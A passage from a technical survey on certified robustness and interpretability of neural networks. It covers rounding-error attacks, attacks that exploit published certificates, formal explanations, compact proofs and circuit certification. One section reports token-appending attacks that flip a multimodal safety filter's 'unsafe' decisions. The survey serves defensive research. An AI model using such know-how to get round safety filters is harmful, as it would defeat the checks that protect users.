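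Moving an object slightly often changes the image by far more than either kind of certificate covers. If a vertical edge between black and white runs the full height of a CIFAR-10 image, shifting it sideways by one pixel changes 32 pixels in three colour channels from one extreme to the other. The l2 length of this change is √96, or 9.8, whereas the largest CIFAR-10 radius reported for LipNeXt was 108/255, or 0.42. Ordinary certificates also don't protect against attackers who corrupt the training data or steal the model.

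### Text and mixed inputs

For text, the usual approach is to limit how many words or tokens (words or pieces of words) an attacker may change. Delattre and colleagues combined such a limit with an l2 budget in 2026, for a safety filter that reads a prompt together with an image. They define the permitted changes as follows:

| Input | Discrete changes | Continuous changes |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and image, suffix attack | Up to d tokens appended | l2 length of the image change |
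| Prompt and image, general attack | Up to d tokens inserted or replaced | l2 length of the image change |
| Census record | Up to d categories changed | l2 length of the change to the numerical fields |

MMCert, an earlier method they discuss, instead limits how many basic elements of each input an attacker may add, delete or modify.

The certified text budgets are small. On 100 prompt-image pairs that at least one method could certify, the filter tolerated 3.07 appended tokens on average. With one appended token, the average image radius was 3.76, compared with 3.99 for a certificate that assumes unchanged text. With five appended tokens, almost no pairs had a certificate, even for an unaltered image. For inserted or replaced tokens, the average budget was 0.33 tokens. In the census data, more than 30% of the records had a certificate at an l2 radius of 1.9 if the categories stayed fixed,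 but none had one beyond 0.75 if two categories could change.

The number of changed tokens is also a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed. Delattre and colleagues observe that replacing one or two tokens often switches the filter's decision on an unsafe prompt. Some of those replacements may make the prompt harmless, and a filter that still flagged it as unsafe would be excessively invariant. Appended text leaves the original request in place, so requiring the same decision is more reasonable in that case.

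The guarantee covers only "unsafe" decisions and depends on a very low threshold for making them. The filter flags a pair if its estimated probability of being unsafe under noise exceeds 0.000046, so one "unsafe" answer among 10,000 noisy copies is enough. Under attacks within the certified budgets, about 74% of the answers became "safe". The certificate still held, but a majority vote would have let those pairs through.

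### Rounding errors

Rounding can break even the basic guarantee, as Murray's counterexamples showed. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) searched for adversarial examples just inside the computed radius. Their success rate was over 50% for random linear classifiers, up to 23% for a linear classifier on MNIST and up to 15% for a neural network on MNIST. They measured the length of each change with ordinary, rounded arithmetic. When they instead required a rigorous upper bound on the length to be within the radius, success rates were lower but still above zero.

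Linear classifiers are easier to attack because their computed radius is meant to equal the exact radius, which leaves no margin for rounding error. A network's certified radius is usually smaller than its exact radius, and this gap can offset some rounding error.

Many of these violations are harmless in practice, since an attacker gains little from a change shorter than the claimed radius only in the thirteenth decimal place. But the rounding errors that Jin and colleagues exploited ranged from 10⁻¹³ to 1,000. Subtracting a fixed safety margin from every radius does not always work, because the error grows with the number of inputs and operations. Jin and colleagues still found violations after reducing the radius by 0.1. Their remedy is interval arithmetic, which tracks a range certain to contain the true value. The classifier then reports the lower end of that range as its radius.

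### Publishing the radius

A certificate can also help an attacker by marking where searching for a different answer is futile. Once the attacker has found an adversarial example, that example's certificate marks a region where every input is also misclassified. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that uses this information. It reports that the attack produced minimal-norm adversarial examples 74% more often than comparable attacks and reduced the median perturbation length by more than 10%. The table compares the attack with projected gradient descent against smoothed classifiers with σ = 0.5. The last column gives the median length for each attack, and the excess is the typical percentage by which the attack's length exceeded the certified radius.

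| Dataset | Attack | Success rate | Excess over radius | Median l2 length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Using certificates | 90% | 82% | 2.02 |
| MNIST | Projected gradient descent | 91% | 96% | 2.17 |
| CIFAR-10 | Using certificates | 91% | 56% | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-10 | Projected gradient descent | 92% | 72% | 0.92 |
| ImageNet | Using certificates | 63% | 127% | 1.14 |
| ImageNet | Projected gradient descent | 82% | 211% | 2.05 |

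The ImageNet comparison is biased in favour of the new attack, because the medians include only successful attempts and the new attack failed on twice as many images, which may have been the hardest ones. Comparing the excess over the certified radius partly corrects for this, and the new attack still does better.

None of these attacks broke a certificate, since every successful change was larger than the certified radius. The attacks also help defenders by narrowing the range in which the exact radius can lie. For a typical CIFAR-10 image in the table, the exact radius is at most about 1.56 times the certified one.

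The researchers recommend releasing only the predicted class, because an attacker who also sees the class probabilities can use them and σ to compute the radius. The attack still outperformed others when σ was only an estimate. Withholding the rest helps mainly against outsiders who can only query the classifier, since anyone with a copy of the network can compute the certificates. It also deprives honest users of information they need to decide how far to trust an answer.

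## Whether a certified radius explains the computation that fails

A certified radius does not explain why a network fails. A mechanistic explanation has to name internal components, but many different arrangements of components can compute the same function and therefore have the same exact radius at every input. Certificates can still support other kinds of explanation. Some methods identify which parts of an input would have to change to change the answer, and some proofs contain information about individual neurons.

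### Networks that compute the same function

The exact radius depends only on which answer the network gives to each input. Swapping two neurons in a layer, together with their connections, changes none of the answers. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 also leaves the answers unchanged, as does replacing the neuron with two copies that each have half the outgoing weight.

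Such edits do change the results of experiments on the components. Deleting one of two copies of a neuron removes only half the contribution that deleting the original would remove. The claim that an attack fails without a particular neuron can therefore be true of one network and false of another that gives the same answer to every input.

The radius from randomized smoothing is also the same for both networks. Radii computed from the weights can differ without any difference in how the networks fail. In the earlier network with two cancelling neurons, multiplying the first neuron's incoming weight by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 raises the product of the layer norms from 2 to 10.1, which lowers the certified radius based on that product from 0.05 to 0.01. Interval bound propagation still gives 0.05, and the network still never changes its answer.

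A certified radius does not determine the mechanism, but it can refute a proposed explanation, because the mechanism determines the network's function and therefore the exact radius. If an explanation implies that a certain change of length 0.3 to an input alters the network's answer, and a valid certificate covers a radius of 0.35 around that input, the explanation is wrong.

### Equal radii and opposite attacks

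A single radius does not even determine how a model's answers change near an input. Stevinson and colleagues show this with two linear models, A and B, which work like the earlier toy classifier. Each has three classes and two hidden dimensions, and uses one direction per class both to represent the evidence for that class and to score it. The first two classes have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) in both models. The third class has direction (1, 1)/√2 in A and (1, −1)/√2 in B.

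Stevinson and colleagues use models A and B to argue that a layer's rank, the number of dimensions it uses, does not determine how attacks work. Both models have rank 2, but the best attack from class 1 to class 2 leaves the evidence for class 3 unchanged in A and lowers it in B.

They do not calculate any radii for these models, so the following calculation is an addition to their example. For the input (1, 0, 0), both models give the three classes scores of 1, 0 and 0.707. Class 1 leads class 3 by 0.293, and dividing this lead by the norm of its gradient gives the distance to a tie:

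| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the lead over class 3 | (0.293, −0.707, −0.293) | (0.293, 0.707, −0.293) |
| Norm of the gradient | 0.820 | 0.820 |
| l2 distance to a tie with class 3 | 0.357 | 0.357 |
| l2 distance to a tie with class 2 | 0.707 | 0.5 |
| Smallest change that reaches a tie | (−0.128, 0.308, 0.128) | (−0.128, −0.308, 0.128) |

The exact radius is 0.357 in both models, but the best attack raises the evidence for class 2 in A and lowers it in B. In A, the directions of classes 2 and 3 overlap positively, so more evidence for class 2 also raises the score of class 3. In B, the overlap is negative. If we apply A's attack to B, class 1's lead grows from 0.293 to 0.436. A defence that limited the evidence for class 2 would block the best attack on A but not the one on B.

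The radii are equal only if evidence can be negative. Stevinson and colleagues' experiments use inputs from 0 to 1, which rules out B's attack because the evidence for class 2 is already 0. In that range, the radius is still 0.357 in A but rises to 0.707 in B.

More measurements would distinguish the two models, since they compute different functions, and their distances to class 2 already differ. But no measurement of inputs and outputs can distinguish A from a copy with all three directions rotated by 45 degrees. If we set the first hidden unit to zero for the input (1, 0, 0), all three scores in A become 0. In the rotated copy, class 3 has the highest score, 0.707, compared with 0.5 for each of the other two.

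An explanation based on the overlaps between directions fits both A and its rotated copy, because rotation preserves angles. Rescaling, however, can change them. If we double the weights into A's first hidden unit and halve the weights out of it, the scores stay the same, but the overlaps change. The cosine between the directions that carry the evidence for classes 1 and 3 into the hidden layer rises from 0.71 to 0.89, and for classes 2 and 3 it falls from 0.71 to 0.45.

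The best attack depends on how much each input's evidence raises each class's score. We can measure this by changing one input at a time, so in this linear model we can predict attacks without looking inside. But we can only see that classes share dimensions by examining the hidden layer, and we can use this to identify which components to change.

### Counterfactual and formal explanations

On some accounts, explaining an answer means saying what would have had to be different for the answer to change. The nearest boundary point provides this explanation. For model A, the answer would have changed with somewhat more evidence for classes 2 and 3 and slightly less for class 1. An exact method can find the nearest boundary point, but a lower bound on its distance is not enough to locate it.

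Formal explanations develop this idea for sets of inputs. Izza and Marques-Silva define two kinds, each for a given perturbation budget:

- A "Why?" explanation is a set of inputs that guarantees the answer. As long as these inputs keep their values, no permitted change to the others can alter it.
- A "Why Not?" explanation is a set of inputs that is enough to change the answer. Some permitted change to these inputs alone alters it.

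Both kinds of set must be minimal, so a "Why?" set with any input removed would no longer guarantee the answer, and a "Why Not?" set with any input removed could no longer change it. Every "Why?" set shares at least one input with every "Why Not?" set, because otherwise the "Why Not?" set could change an answer that the "Why?" set guarantees.

A robustness verifier can find these sets by answering a series of questions about adversarial examples. To find a "Why Not?" set, the algorithm starts with every input free to change. It then fixes the inputs one at a time, and frees an input again if no adversarial example remains without it. For model A at (1, 0, 0) with an l2 budget of 0.45, it proceeds as follows:

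1. Fix input 1. Changing inputs 2 and 3 can still alter the answer at a distance of 0.383, so input 1 stays fixed.
2. Fix input 2 as well. Changing input 3 alone would require a distance of 1, so input 2 becomes free again.
3. Fix input 3. Changing input 2 alone is enough at a distance of 0.414, so input 3 stays fixed.

The result is the set containing only input 2. This set is also the "Why?" explanation, because no change within the budget alters the answer while input 2 stays at 0. The explanation reveals a fault, since the evidence for class 2 should be irrelevant to a choice between classes 1 and 3.

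Model B has the same explanations as A at this budget, although its attack moves input 2 in the opposite direction. The adversarial example found in the process shows the direction, but neither it nor the set identifies a hidden unit. The rotated copy of A again has the same explanations as A.

Formal explanations are informative only at budgets too large to certify. Below the exact radius, no permitted change alters the answer, so the "Why?" set is empty and there is no "Why Not?" set. A certificate at a given budget therefore shows that a formal explanation at that budget would be uninformative.

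Izza and Marques-Silva computed "Why Not?" sets for two image classifiers under l-infinity budgets. For a traffic-sign classifier with a budget of 0.03, the average set contained 218 pixels, or 21% of the image, and took 77 seconds to compute. For an MNIST classifier with a budget of 0.08, it contained 360 pixels, or 46%, and took 188 seconds. A person can learn little about why a digit is fragile from a list of nearly half the pixels, although Izza and Marques-Silva regard these sets as succinct. Smaller sets may exist, because the algorithm guarantees only that no pixel in its set is superfluous. Checking the pixels in another order can give a different set.

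### The neurons that a proof relies on

Proofs based on a network's weights are calculated through its neurons, so they might reveal more about the computation than a radius does. Banerjee, Singh and Singh (2023), in *Interpreting Robustness Proofs of Deep Neural Networks*, tried to extract this information from the last hidden layer. For a given image and budget, a verifier computes the range of values each neuron in that layer can take, which they call a proof feature.

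They then look for a small set of neurons that is sufficient for the proof. This means that the verifier can still prove the answer stable after someone sets the outgoing weights of all the other neurons to zero. Each neuron's priority is the largest amount it can contribute to the margin in either direction. The algorithm, SuPFEx, works like this:

1. Take the half of the candidate neurons with the highest priorities, and run the verifier with only these and any neurons already kept for good.
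2. If the proof succeeds, discard the other half. If it fails, keep the high-priority half for good and search the other half.
3. Repeat until no candidates remain.

The algorithm halves the candidates with each run of the verifier, so it needs only about ten runs for a layer of 1,000 neurons. It does not always find the smallest sufficient set.

Banerjee and colleagues applied it to networks with four kinds of training, using 500 test images for each network. The l-infinity budgets were small enough for ordinary networks to have proofs, at 0.02 for MNIST and 0.2/255 for CIFAR-10. CROWN-IBP is a certified training method, and COLT combines adversarial and certified training. The table shows the average number of neurons kept, for images with a proof:

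| Training | MNIST, neurons in layer | MNIST, neurons kept | CIFAR-10, neurons in layer | CIFAR-10, neurons kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 256 | 2.2 | 100 | 10.4 |
| Adversarial | 1,000 | 5.6 | 100 | 8.0 |
| CROWN-IBP | 128 | 5.8 | 256 | 5.3 |
| COLT | 250 | 7.4 | 250 | 9.1 |

These small numbers do not show that the networks compute their answers with so few neurons. Suppose one neuron is always active within the budget and has a larger outgoing weight to the correct class than to any other. If we ignore the biases, that neuron alone is enough for a proof, however much the other neurons contribute.

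To see what the neurons respond to, Banerjee and colleagues averaged the gradient of the highest-priority neuron's output over 100 random images within the budget. They then compared the resulting maps by eye, treating pixels on the object as meaningful and pixels in the background as spurious.

The maps for ordinary networks included parts of the object but also many background pixels. Adversarial training removed some of the background. CROWN-IBP removed most of it but also lost meaningful parts of the object. The COLT maps looked best because they left out the background and kept the object. Training with a larger budget made the maps of adversarially trained and COLT networks more selective.

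The published 2024 version of *Interpreting Robustness Proofs of Deep Neural Networks* makes more cautious claims. It states that proofs for ordinary networks rely more on spurious features than proofs for robust ones do. Banerjee and colleagues claim only that combined training tends to achieve a middle ground. The caution is appropriate because the comparison rests on visual judgements of representative images.

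Counting the background as spurious is also doubtful for digits, because a missing stroke can be as informative as a present one. *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness* (Noack, Ahern and colleagues, 2020) reports dark spots in the background of a 3 in the gradient maps of a robust MNIST network. Filling in those spots would have turned the 3 into a 6.

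A proof shows why an answer is safe, but the neurons responsible for that safety may also not be the ones an attack uses. Suppose the margin is 3a − 2b, where neuron a can vary between 1 and 1.1 within the perturbation budget and neuron b between 0 and 1, so the margin is always at least 3 − 2 = 1. SuPFEx keeps a and discards b because 3a alone is always positive. But changes in b can lower the margin by up to 2, compared with at most 0.3 for changes in a. An attacker with a larger budget would probably act through b, which the explanation leaves out.

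For robustly trained networks, changing the verifier usually did not change the results. Banerjee and colleagues repeated the extraction on these networks with interval bound propagation instead of DeepZ, the more precise verifier they had used before. The two verifiers gave exactly the same set of neurons in 82% to 97% of cases, depending on the network. This comparison covers only images for which both verifiers found a proof, and interval bound propagation could not produce most of the proofs for ordinary networks.

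### Whether robust networks are easier to interpret

Robust networks might be easier to explain, even if a certificate is not an explanation. The evidence is strongest for input gradients, weaker for neurons and almost absent for circuits.

The input gradient of a class score measures how fast the score changes as each pixel gets brighter. Noack and colleagues cite several studies in which the gradients of robust networks highlighted recognisable parts of the object. Most of this evidence is visual too, but one of the studies includes a proof that a form of robust training aligns the gradient with the image in linear models.

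Noack and colleagues then tested the reverse, whether training a network to have clear gradients makes it robust. They added two terms to the training loss, one rewarding similarity between the gradient of the correct class's score and a target map, and the other penalising large gradients. The target maps came from an adversarially trained network. To make them clearer, they averaged the gradients over 50 noisy copies of each image and removed the weak values.

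For comparison, they trained networks with maps from an ordinary network, with maps whose pixels they had shuffled, and with a penalty on large gradients but no map. The CIFAR-10 results under l-infinity attacks were:

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Under attack, 4/255 | Under attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Gradient penalty, no map | 85.4% | 32.3% | 2.5% |
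| Shuffled maps | 85.7% | 29.2% | 1.9% |
| Maps from an ordinary network | 84.4% | 28.0% | 1.8% |
| Maps from a robust network | 85.7% | 46.6% | 14.3% |
| Adversarial, l2 80/255 | 90.3% | 59.4% | 25.4% |

Shuffled maps raised accuracy at 4/255 from 0.7% to 29.2%, so much of the improvement has nothing to do with interpretability. This part probably comes from the penalty, which makes the gradients smaller. Maps from a robust network added another 17 percentage points, which smaller gradients cannot explain. On MNIST, shuffling more of the pixels lowered accuracy under attack even though it also made the gradients smaller.

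Noack and colleagues attribute the additional gain to the clarity of the maps. But the maps also carry information about which pixels a robust network uses, and this could help whether or not people find the maps clear. The researchers reply that averaging over noisy copies, which makes the maps clearer, raised accuracy at 4/255 from 39.9% to 46.6%. This doesn't settle the question, because averaging also gives the network a less noisy target to learn from. A better test would use clear maps that do not come from a robust network. The accuracies may also be too high, because the attack follows gradients, which the training deliberately shrinks.

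Even clear gradients would not reveal the mechanism. Networks that compute the same function have the same input gradients, just as they have the same exact radius, even if they compute it differently. Stevinson and colleagues similarly distinguish their account, which concerns directions in a hidden layer, from work on gradients that people can recognise.

The evidence on neurons and other internal features is mixed. Engstrom and colleagues (2019) found that adversarial training made it much easier to produce recognisable images of what a network represents internally. But such images are weak evidence about what single neurons do, since random directions in activation space can give equally coherent ones. The autoencoder results also conflict. Gorton and Lewis found the activations of adversarially trained networks easier to reconstruct, while Bereska and colleagues counted more features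 in the deepest layers of such a network, which could make those layers harder to describe.

None of these studies compares circuits in robust and ordinary networks. The sets of neurons found by SuPFEx look a little like circuits, because each set preserves a behaviour when the rest of its layer is removed. However, each set comes from a single layer and includes none of the connections that produce that layer's activations. The behaviour it preserves is the verifier's ability to prove the answer stable.

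### What each kind of certificate can support

Exact verification supports the most kinds of explanation because it either proves that an answer is stable or produces an adversarial example. It can therefore find the nearest boundary point and both kinds of formal explanation, but only for networks small enough to verify many times.

Faster deterministic methods, such as linear relaxation, can support only "Why?" explanations. If the method proves that the answer cannot change while certain inputs stay fixed, those inputs guarantee the answer, although some of them may be unnecessary. If the proof fails, the remaining inputs may still be unable to change the answer, so the method cannot establish a "Why Not?" explanation. Attacks can support only "Why Not?" explanations. A successful attack shows which inputs are enough to change the answer, but the fixed inputs may not guarantee the answer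 even when an attack fails.

The standard smoothing certificate cannot distinguish one input coordinate from another, because its bound depends only on the length of the change. Holding some coordinates fixed therefore does not enlarge the certified radius. The certificate also applies to the smoothed classifier, whose nearest boundary point may be far from the base network's.

Methods that track the range of each neuron can also show which neurons are sufficient for a proof. To explain a failure mechanistically, researchers would also have to change those neurons and test whether attacks succeed or fail as predicted. An exact verifier could help with this test. If a neuron is responsible for a failure at a given perturbation budget, the verifier should be able to prove the answer stable at that budget once an edit removes the neuron's effect. A faster, inexact verifier might succeed only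 because the edited network is easier to analyse.

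## Whether knowing the mechanism can yield a guarantee

Knowing how a network works can reduce the computation needed to prove something about it by a factor of millions. The best example so far, however, is a proof about the average accuracy of one-layer transformers, not their robustness to small input changes. Other recent proofs, which concern circuits, guarantee properties of an explanation rather than the stability of the network's answer.

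### Attacks on modular addition

Addition modulo 113 means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 113, much as a clock does with 12. Researchers have worked out in unusual detail how small networks learn this task. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) argues that two earlier accounts, "clock" and "pizza", describe the same algorithm, though they had seemed to describe different ones.

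The 2025 preprint of the superposition paper by Stevinson and colleagues includes an attack on such a network, which had three hidden layers and 100% test accuracy. The network places each number at an angle on about seven circles. On the circle with frequency k, the number a sits at 360° × k × a/113. The network stores the sine and cosine of each angle and combines those of the two inputs with the identity cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B. In idealised form, the score of a possible answer c is:

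score of c = sum over the seven frequencies of cos(360° × k × (a + b − c)/113)

The correct answer scores 7, because every cosine is 1. On the circle with k = 1, the next number scores 0.998, so that circle alone would hardly separate neighbours. On circles with larger k, neighbours lie further apart.

These sines and cosines have perpendicular directions, so the network has no superposition, yet it is still vulnerable. The input encodes a as a list of 113 entries, with a 1 in position a and 0 elsewhere, and the attacker may change every entry slightly. For the sum 0 + 0, Stevinson and colleagues report these smallest successful budgets:

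| Attack on the first number | Smallest successful l2 budget |
|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 0.17 |
| Combination of cosines derived from the algorithm | 0.22 |
| Change to a single entry | 0.97 |
| Random noise | 2.04 |
| Same change to every entry | 6.20 |

The derived attack needs no search and is only about 30% longer than one found by projected gradient descent. These figures come from a single sum, and the preprint's description does not make clear whether the figure for noise is a length or a limit on each entry.

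The idealised network also predicts the size of the attack, although the preprint does not include this calculation. If the correct answer leads a rival by S, the gradient of the lead has norm √(113 × S), so the distance to a tie is S/√(113 × S) = √(S/113). With seven randomly chosen frequencies, the closest rival trails by about 3, which gives a distance of 0.16. The close match with 0.17 may be partly luck, because the calculation ignores the ReLU layers and treats all frequencies as equally important. The idealised network also explains why changing every entry equally is so ineffective. Each cosine wave sums to zero over the 113 positions, so the features do not change.

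In 2026, *Attacking the Representation Manifold* made and tested similar predictions. It separates a perturbation into two parts. One shifts a number's angle on a circle, which makes it resemble a different number. The other changes its distance from the centre, which makes that circle count for more or less. The paper predicts that efficient attacks will target the frequencies the network uses. In the experiments, successful attacks concentrated on those frequencies, and attacks restricted to them were competitive with unrestricted projected gradient descent. Attacks also transferred better between networks that shared more features.

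The attack's concentration on seven frequencies is not very surprising. The network's output depends only on those frequencies, so an attack that follows the gradient will use them almost automatically. The study's prediction that adversarial training should make the network use more frequencies is more informative, because it concerns how the network itself will change.

The idealised network shows why more frequencies would help. If it used all 56 distinct frequencies of addition modulo 113, the correct answer would have a lead of 56.5 over every rival, and the distance to a tie would be √(56.5/113) = 0.71. This is half the distance between the codes of two different numbers, so no classifier could achieve a larger distance for every number. But each frequency takes up two dimensions, so all 56 would need 112, and Stevinson and colleagues' network represents each number in only 100. This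 fits the 2026 study, which links the broader range of frequencies to a trade-off between capacity and robustness.

Stevinson and colleagues also tried certified training, using a method based on interval bound propagation. The table shows the percentage of sums for which they could verify the answer under l-infinity changes:

| Budget at test time | Ordinary training | Certified training, budget 0.0001 | Certified training, budget 0.001 |
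|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 76.0% | 93.8% | 100% |
| 0.002 | 0% | 0% | 95.7% |
| 0.005 | 0% | 0% | 85.3% |

When the certified networks were attacked with larger perturbation budgets, the successful perturbations still used the networks' key frequencies. Certified training had mainly increased the size of the change an attacker needed, without removing the weakness.

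The zeros for ordinary training probably come from a loose verifier. Changing 113 entries by 0.002 each gives a perturbation with an l2 length of 0.02, about an eighth of the shortest attack on 0 + 0. Unless that sum is unusually robust, or the two experiments perturbed different quantities, most of these answers were stable but the verifier could not prove it. Certified training may therefore have improved the results partly by making the network easier to verify.

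The verifier did not use the known algorithm. The formula √(S/113) uses it and takes almost no computation, but it is not a proof because it ignores the difference between the real network and the idealised one. Researchers have to bound that difference to turn an explanation into a guarantee.

### Compact proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues did this for a simpler task in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). Their transformers read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each has one layer with a single attention head, which takes a weighted average of information from the four positions. The researchers trained 151 of these networks with different random seeds, with an average accuracy of 99.92%. They also checked their approach on another 604 networks with different input lengths.

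Each network's attention head gives a number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number smaller by 1. It then copies the numbers it attends to into the output scores, in proportion to their weights. A direct path from the last number to the output also contributes a little, as do the positions of the numbers. Removing the effect of position on attention left average accuracy practically unchanged, at 99.93%.

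A mechanistic explanation usually leaves some parts of a network unexplained. Researchers often test an explanation by setting these parts to zero or to an average value and checking that the network still behaves the same way. A proof must instead assume that these parts take the worst values they could have, which Gross and colleagues call "pessimal ablation". This assumption is the main difference between testing an explanation and deriving a guarantee from it.

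Their proofs consist of a program that computes a lower bound on a network's accuracy from its weights and a mathematical argument that the bound holds for any network of this type. The argument is short, so the length of a proof is roughly the number of operations the program performs.

The longest proof runs the network on all 64⁴ sequences, or about 17 million, and needs no explanation of how the network works. A much shorter proof uses the network's structure. Because attention computes a weighted average, the network must get the sequence 5, 9, 30, 12 right if it gets certain simpler sequences right, such as 5, 5, 30, 12 and 9, 9, 30, 12. These simpler sequences have the same largest number and the same last number, and at most one other value, so the program only has to check sequences with at most three distinct numbers.

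Still shorter proofs bound the parts of the network separately. This can make the bound much looser when two parts depend on the same quantity. Suppose one part contributes 10y to the margin and another contributes −10y plus noise between −0.1 and 0.1, where y is 0 or 1. The sum is never below −0.1. But minimising each part separately gives 0 and −10.1, so the bound is −10.1. Moving the second part's average, −10y, into the first part before minimising gives the correct bound of −0.1. Knowing which parts hardly vary with a given input helps identify where this regrouping will help.

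Altogether, Gross and colleagues created 102 proof strategies. The table shows average results for some of them:

| Proof strategy | Operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check at most three distinct numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Bound the parts separately, with regrouping | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Bound the parts separately, without regrouping | 2 million | 34.9% |
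| Approximate the attention scores | 4 million | 67.5% |
| Approximate the direct path | 2 million | 63.3% |
| Approximate the direct path, with a simpler error bound | 2 million | 0.0003% |

The 95.3% proof takes about four million times fewer operations than the exhaustive one. Cutting the operations another sixteenfold lowers the guarantee by 25 percentage points. The proof in the last row is valid but guarantees practically nothing.

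Sequences where the correct answer leads only narrowly show why the bounds fall so far below the true accuracy. For the sequence 29, 29, 30, 29, the head gives the 30 a weight of about 0.53 and the three 29s a total of 0.47. Copying raises the score of the copied number by about 22 on average relative to other numbers, so 30 leads 29 by only 22 × 0.07, or about 1.5. The entries of the direct path are typically 2.5 in size. They rarely combine to reverse the answer in the real network, but a proof that assumes the worst about them has to count this sequence as an error.

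Better explanations made shorter proofs possible. Gross and colleagues measure how much a proof leaves unexplained by counting the free parameters still needed to describe the network's behaviour. The exhaustive proof leaves about a billion, and the shorter ones leave between 4,000 and 16,000. The accuracy bounds also depended on how well the explanation fitted the particular network. Some proofs treat the attention scores as varying along a single direction, and their bounds tended to be tighter for networks in which that direction was more dominant. For the proof strategy with the clearest trend, the degree of dominance accounted for 41% of the variation in the bounds.

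A proof can help judge an explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) mentions a case in which two research groups gave apparently valid but incompatible explanations of the same network. The paper calls compact proofs a promising approach because they favor explanations that combine several good qualities. A tighter bound for the same amount of computation is a reason to prefer one explanation over its rival. The comparison is imperfect because a loose bound may only mean that nobody has found the right mathematical trick.

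### Errors that accumulate

The main obstacle to a guarantee is the part of the network that looks like noise. The table of attention scores is a product of several weight matrices. A single direction describes the table very well, and the next direction is more than 600 times weaker. Replacing each matrix in the product with a one-direction approximation also causes only a small error. But when Gross and colleagues assumed that these small errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy bound useless.

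The product of layer norms is a loose bound for a similar reason. Multiplying the attention matrices together would give the actual error, but the shorter proof was meant to avoid that computationally intensive step. Gross and colleagues suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why errors fail to accumulate. They suggest replacing worst-case assumptions with estimates of typical behavior, which would no longer give a strict guarantee.

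They also could not find a bound for the copying step that takes little compute, probably because they do not fully understand how the network copies 64 numbers through 32 dimensions. Their transformers lack the ReLU layers that most networks have. A later paper, *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), tries to compress the explanation of such layers in modular addition networks, interpreting the layers as computing a numerical integral.

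### Average accuracy and robustness

A bound on average accuracy does not guarantee a correct answer on any particular input. With 17 million equally likely sequences, a proven accuracy of 95.3% allows nearly 800,000 errors, and an attacker may be able to choose one of them. The bound would guarantee every answer only if it allowed less than one error, which requires an accuracy above 99.99999%. A certified radius, by contrast, covers every input in its ball, however unlikely, but none outside it.

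The proof based on three distinct numbers contains more information than its average because it shows which sequences the network is guaranteed to get right. One could check whether these include every sequence that an attacker can reach by replacing one number. If they do, the proof would provide a robustness certificate derived partly from an explanation, although for a task with no continuous inputs.

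Average accuracy is also hard to define for images. Gross and colleagues can list every input and give each the same probability. No one has a comparable description of all natural photographs, so a proof of average accuracy on them would first need a precise definition of their distribution.

### Certifying a circuit

Two methods from 2026 prove statements about circuits. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, certify that a circuit behaves like the full network. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, certify that the search for a circuit gives a stable result. Hadad and colleagues have two versions of their guarantee:

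| Guarantee | Held fixed | Allowed to vary | What the proof establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input robustness (Hadad and colleagues) | Network, circuit, and constant values for everything outside the circuit | The input, within a ball | The circuit's scores stay within δ of the network's |
| Patching robustness (Hadad and colleagues) | Network, circuit and input | The values outside the circuit, over everything they can be for inputs in a region | The circuit's scores stay within δ of the network's |
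| Dataset stability (Anani and colleagues) | Network and search algorithm | The example inputs used in the search, up to r edits | Which components belong to the circuit |

To prove input robustness, Hadad and colleagues place a copy of the circuit next to the full network, feed both the same input, and use an ordinary verifier to bound the difference between their outputs. For patching robustness, they give the circuit and the network separate inputs and take the values outside the circuit from the network's run. They tested both methods on image classifiers that are common in verification research. Even extremely small changes could make a circuit disagree with the network when a standard method had chosen that circuit by checking only sampled inputs.

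Neither version guarantees that the network's answer is stable. If a small change to the input alters the network's answer, a faithful circuit's answer should normally change too. But a stable circuit would imply a stable network. If every score of the circuit is within δ of the network's, each margin differs by at most 2δ. So if δ = 0.3 and the circuit's margin never falls below 1 in the ball, the network's margin never falls below 0.4. This saves no work, however, because the verifier must analyse the whole network to prove that δ is 0.3.

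The certificate could be more useful for explaining attacks. If the ball is large enough to contain an adversarial example, a certified circuit must match the network's scores on that example to within δ. Researchers could then study the failure in the circuit, knowing that what they left out changes the scores by at most δ.

Even a certified circuit may not be the only one. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a network of six components that each output 0 or 1. The network outputs 1 if an odd number of components output 1, and its output always equals the second input, x₂. One component outputs x₂, so it is a faithful circuit by itself. Of two other components, one outputs x₁ and the other outputs 1 when exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is 1. Together they also give x₂, but neither can do so alone. The two circuits share no components, though both compute the right answer and neither has a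 superfluous part.

Finding small circuits also takes a lot of computation. For a network with 1,000 components, a binary search needs about ten verifications, but it guarantees only that at least one component of the resulting circuit is essential. Ensuring that no single component can be removed without losing faithfulness may take up to about a million verifications, and removing two at once might still leave a faithful circuit.

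### Certifying the search for a circuit

A search algorithm finds the circuit for "crocodile" from a set of crocodile images, and replacing a few of them can change the result. Anani and colleagues address this weakness by adapting randomized smoothing. Their method deletes each example with a fixed probability p, runs the search on what remains, and repeats this many times. It certifies a component as part of the circuit if the component appears in more than a share τ of the runs, and as outside the circuit if it is absent from more than that share. Otherwise the method abstains.

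An edit to the example set can affect a run only if the edited example survives the deletion. The sampling deletes all r edited examples with probability pʳ, so r edits can lower a component's share by at most 1 − pʳ. A share above τ therefore stays above one half as long as pʳ is at least 1.5 − τ, which gives:

certified number of edits = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

With p = 0.9, this is 4 when τ = 0.9 and only 6 when τ is close to 1, so tolerating more edits requires deleting more of the examples in each run.

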